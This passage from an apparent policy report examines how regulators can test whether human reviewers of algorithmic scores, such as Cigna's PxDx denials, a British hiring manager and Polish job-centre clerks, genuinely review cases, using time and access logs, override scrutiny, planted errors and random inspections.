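Time logs cost little because most software already records when someone opens and closes a case. They are good at exposing a formality, as the Cigna figure shows, but a long time doesn't prove a real review, since a file can stay open while the agent is away. Averages can also mislead. A hiring manager who spends six minutes on each of 100 green candidates and three seconds on each of 300 red ones averages about a minute and a half per candidate. The regulator should ask for the times on refusals alone, and preferably for the whole distribution. Employers can also use the same logs to make staff work faster. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

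Access logs record whether anyone opened the documents behind a score, which would have settled much of the dispute about PxDx. They cost about as little as time logs, but they are nearly useless with a side-by-side screen, which opens the file automatically with the score. To make the log more informative, the landlord would have to put the credit report and the eviction record behind separate links, which would make the agent's work slightly harder. An agent could still click a link without reading the document, and the log would not show a phone call to a previous landlord.

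Finally, a regulator can find out what happens to people who disagree with the algorithm. It can check whether an override needs a written explanation or a supervisor's signature when agreement needs neither, and whether overrides count against staff in performance reviews. It can learn some of this easily from written policies, but uncovering informal pressure takes confidential interviews, and current employees may not speak freely. Even Cigna's former doctors would talk to reporters only anonymously. Some scrutiny of overrides is reasonable, since Office B's agents would have done less damage if someone had questioned theirs. An employer could ask for a short reason whichever way the agent decides, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing.

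Taking the reports about Cigna, the British case study and the Polish job centres at face value, the five checks would have worked quite differently in each:

| Check | Cigna's batch denials | British manager and the red candidates | Polish clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Effective, if the file contradicts the code | Effective, if some strong candidates get a red rating | Difficult, because clerks interview each person |
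| Recorded first judgment | Effective, because doctors would need to open the file | Effective, because the manager could not skip the reds | Would show how often clerks disagreed and gave in |
| Time log | Effective | Effective only if the regulator separates reds from greens | Weak, because the interview takes time anyway |
| Access log | Effective | Weak if the answers appear beside the rating | Weak, because clerks enter the data themselves |
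| Penalties for disagreeing | Would reveal the scorecards, but not whether doctors feared to disagree | Unclear | Effective |

Regulators could require logs from every firm that claims an exemption, because the logs cost little to keep. The logs would reveal the most blatant cases, and a regulator could reserve tests with planted errors for firms whose logs look plausible but whose refusals affect many people. A small landlord's agent may handle too few applications for any of the statistical checks to work, so an inspector would have to read the files.

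### Finding the firms to check

A regulator can run these checks only if it knows which firms use a tool. New York's department started with companies that had already published audits, and the ICO started with volunteers. The firms most likely to be misusing an exemption may be in neither group.

Random inspections of employers without a published audit would help. If 5% of these employers were breaking the law, a regulator that inspected 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. Inspectors would have to ask each employer what software it used, see a demonstration, and look at some rejected applications. That takes more work than searching websites, but it would also let the city estimate how many employers use a covered tool, which the Cornell students could not determine.
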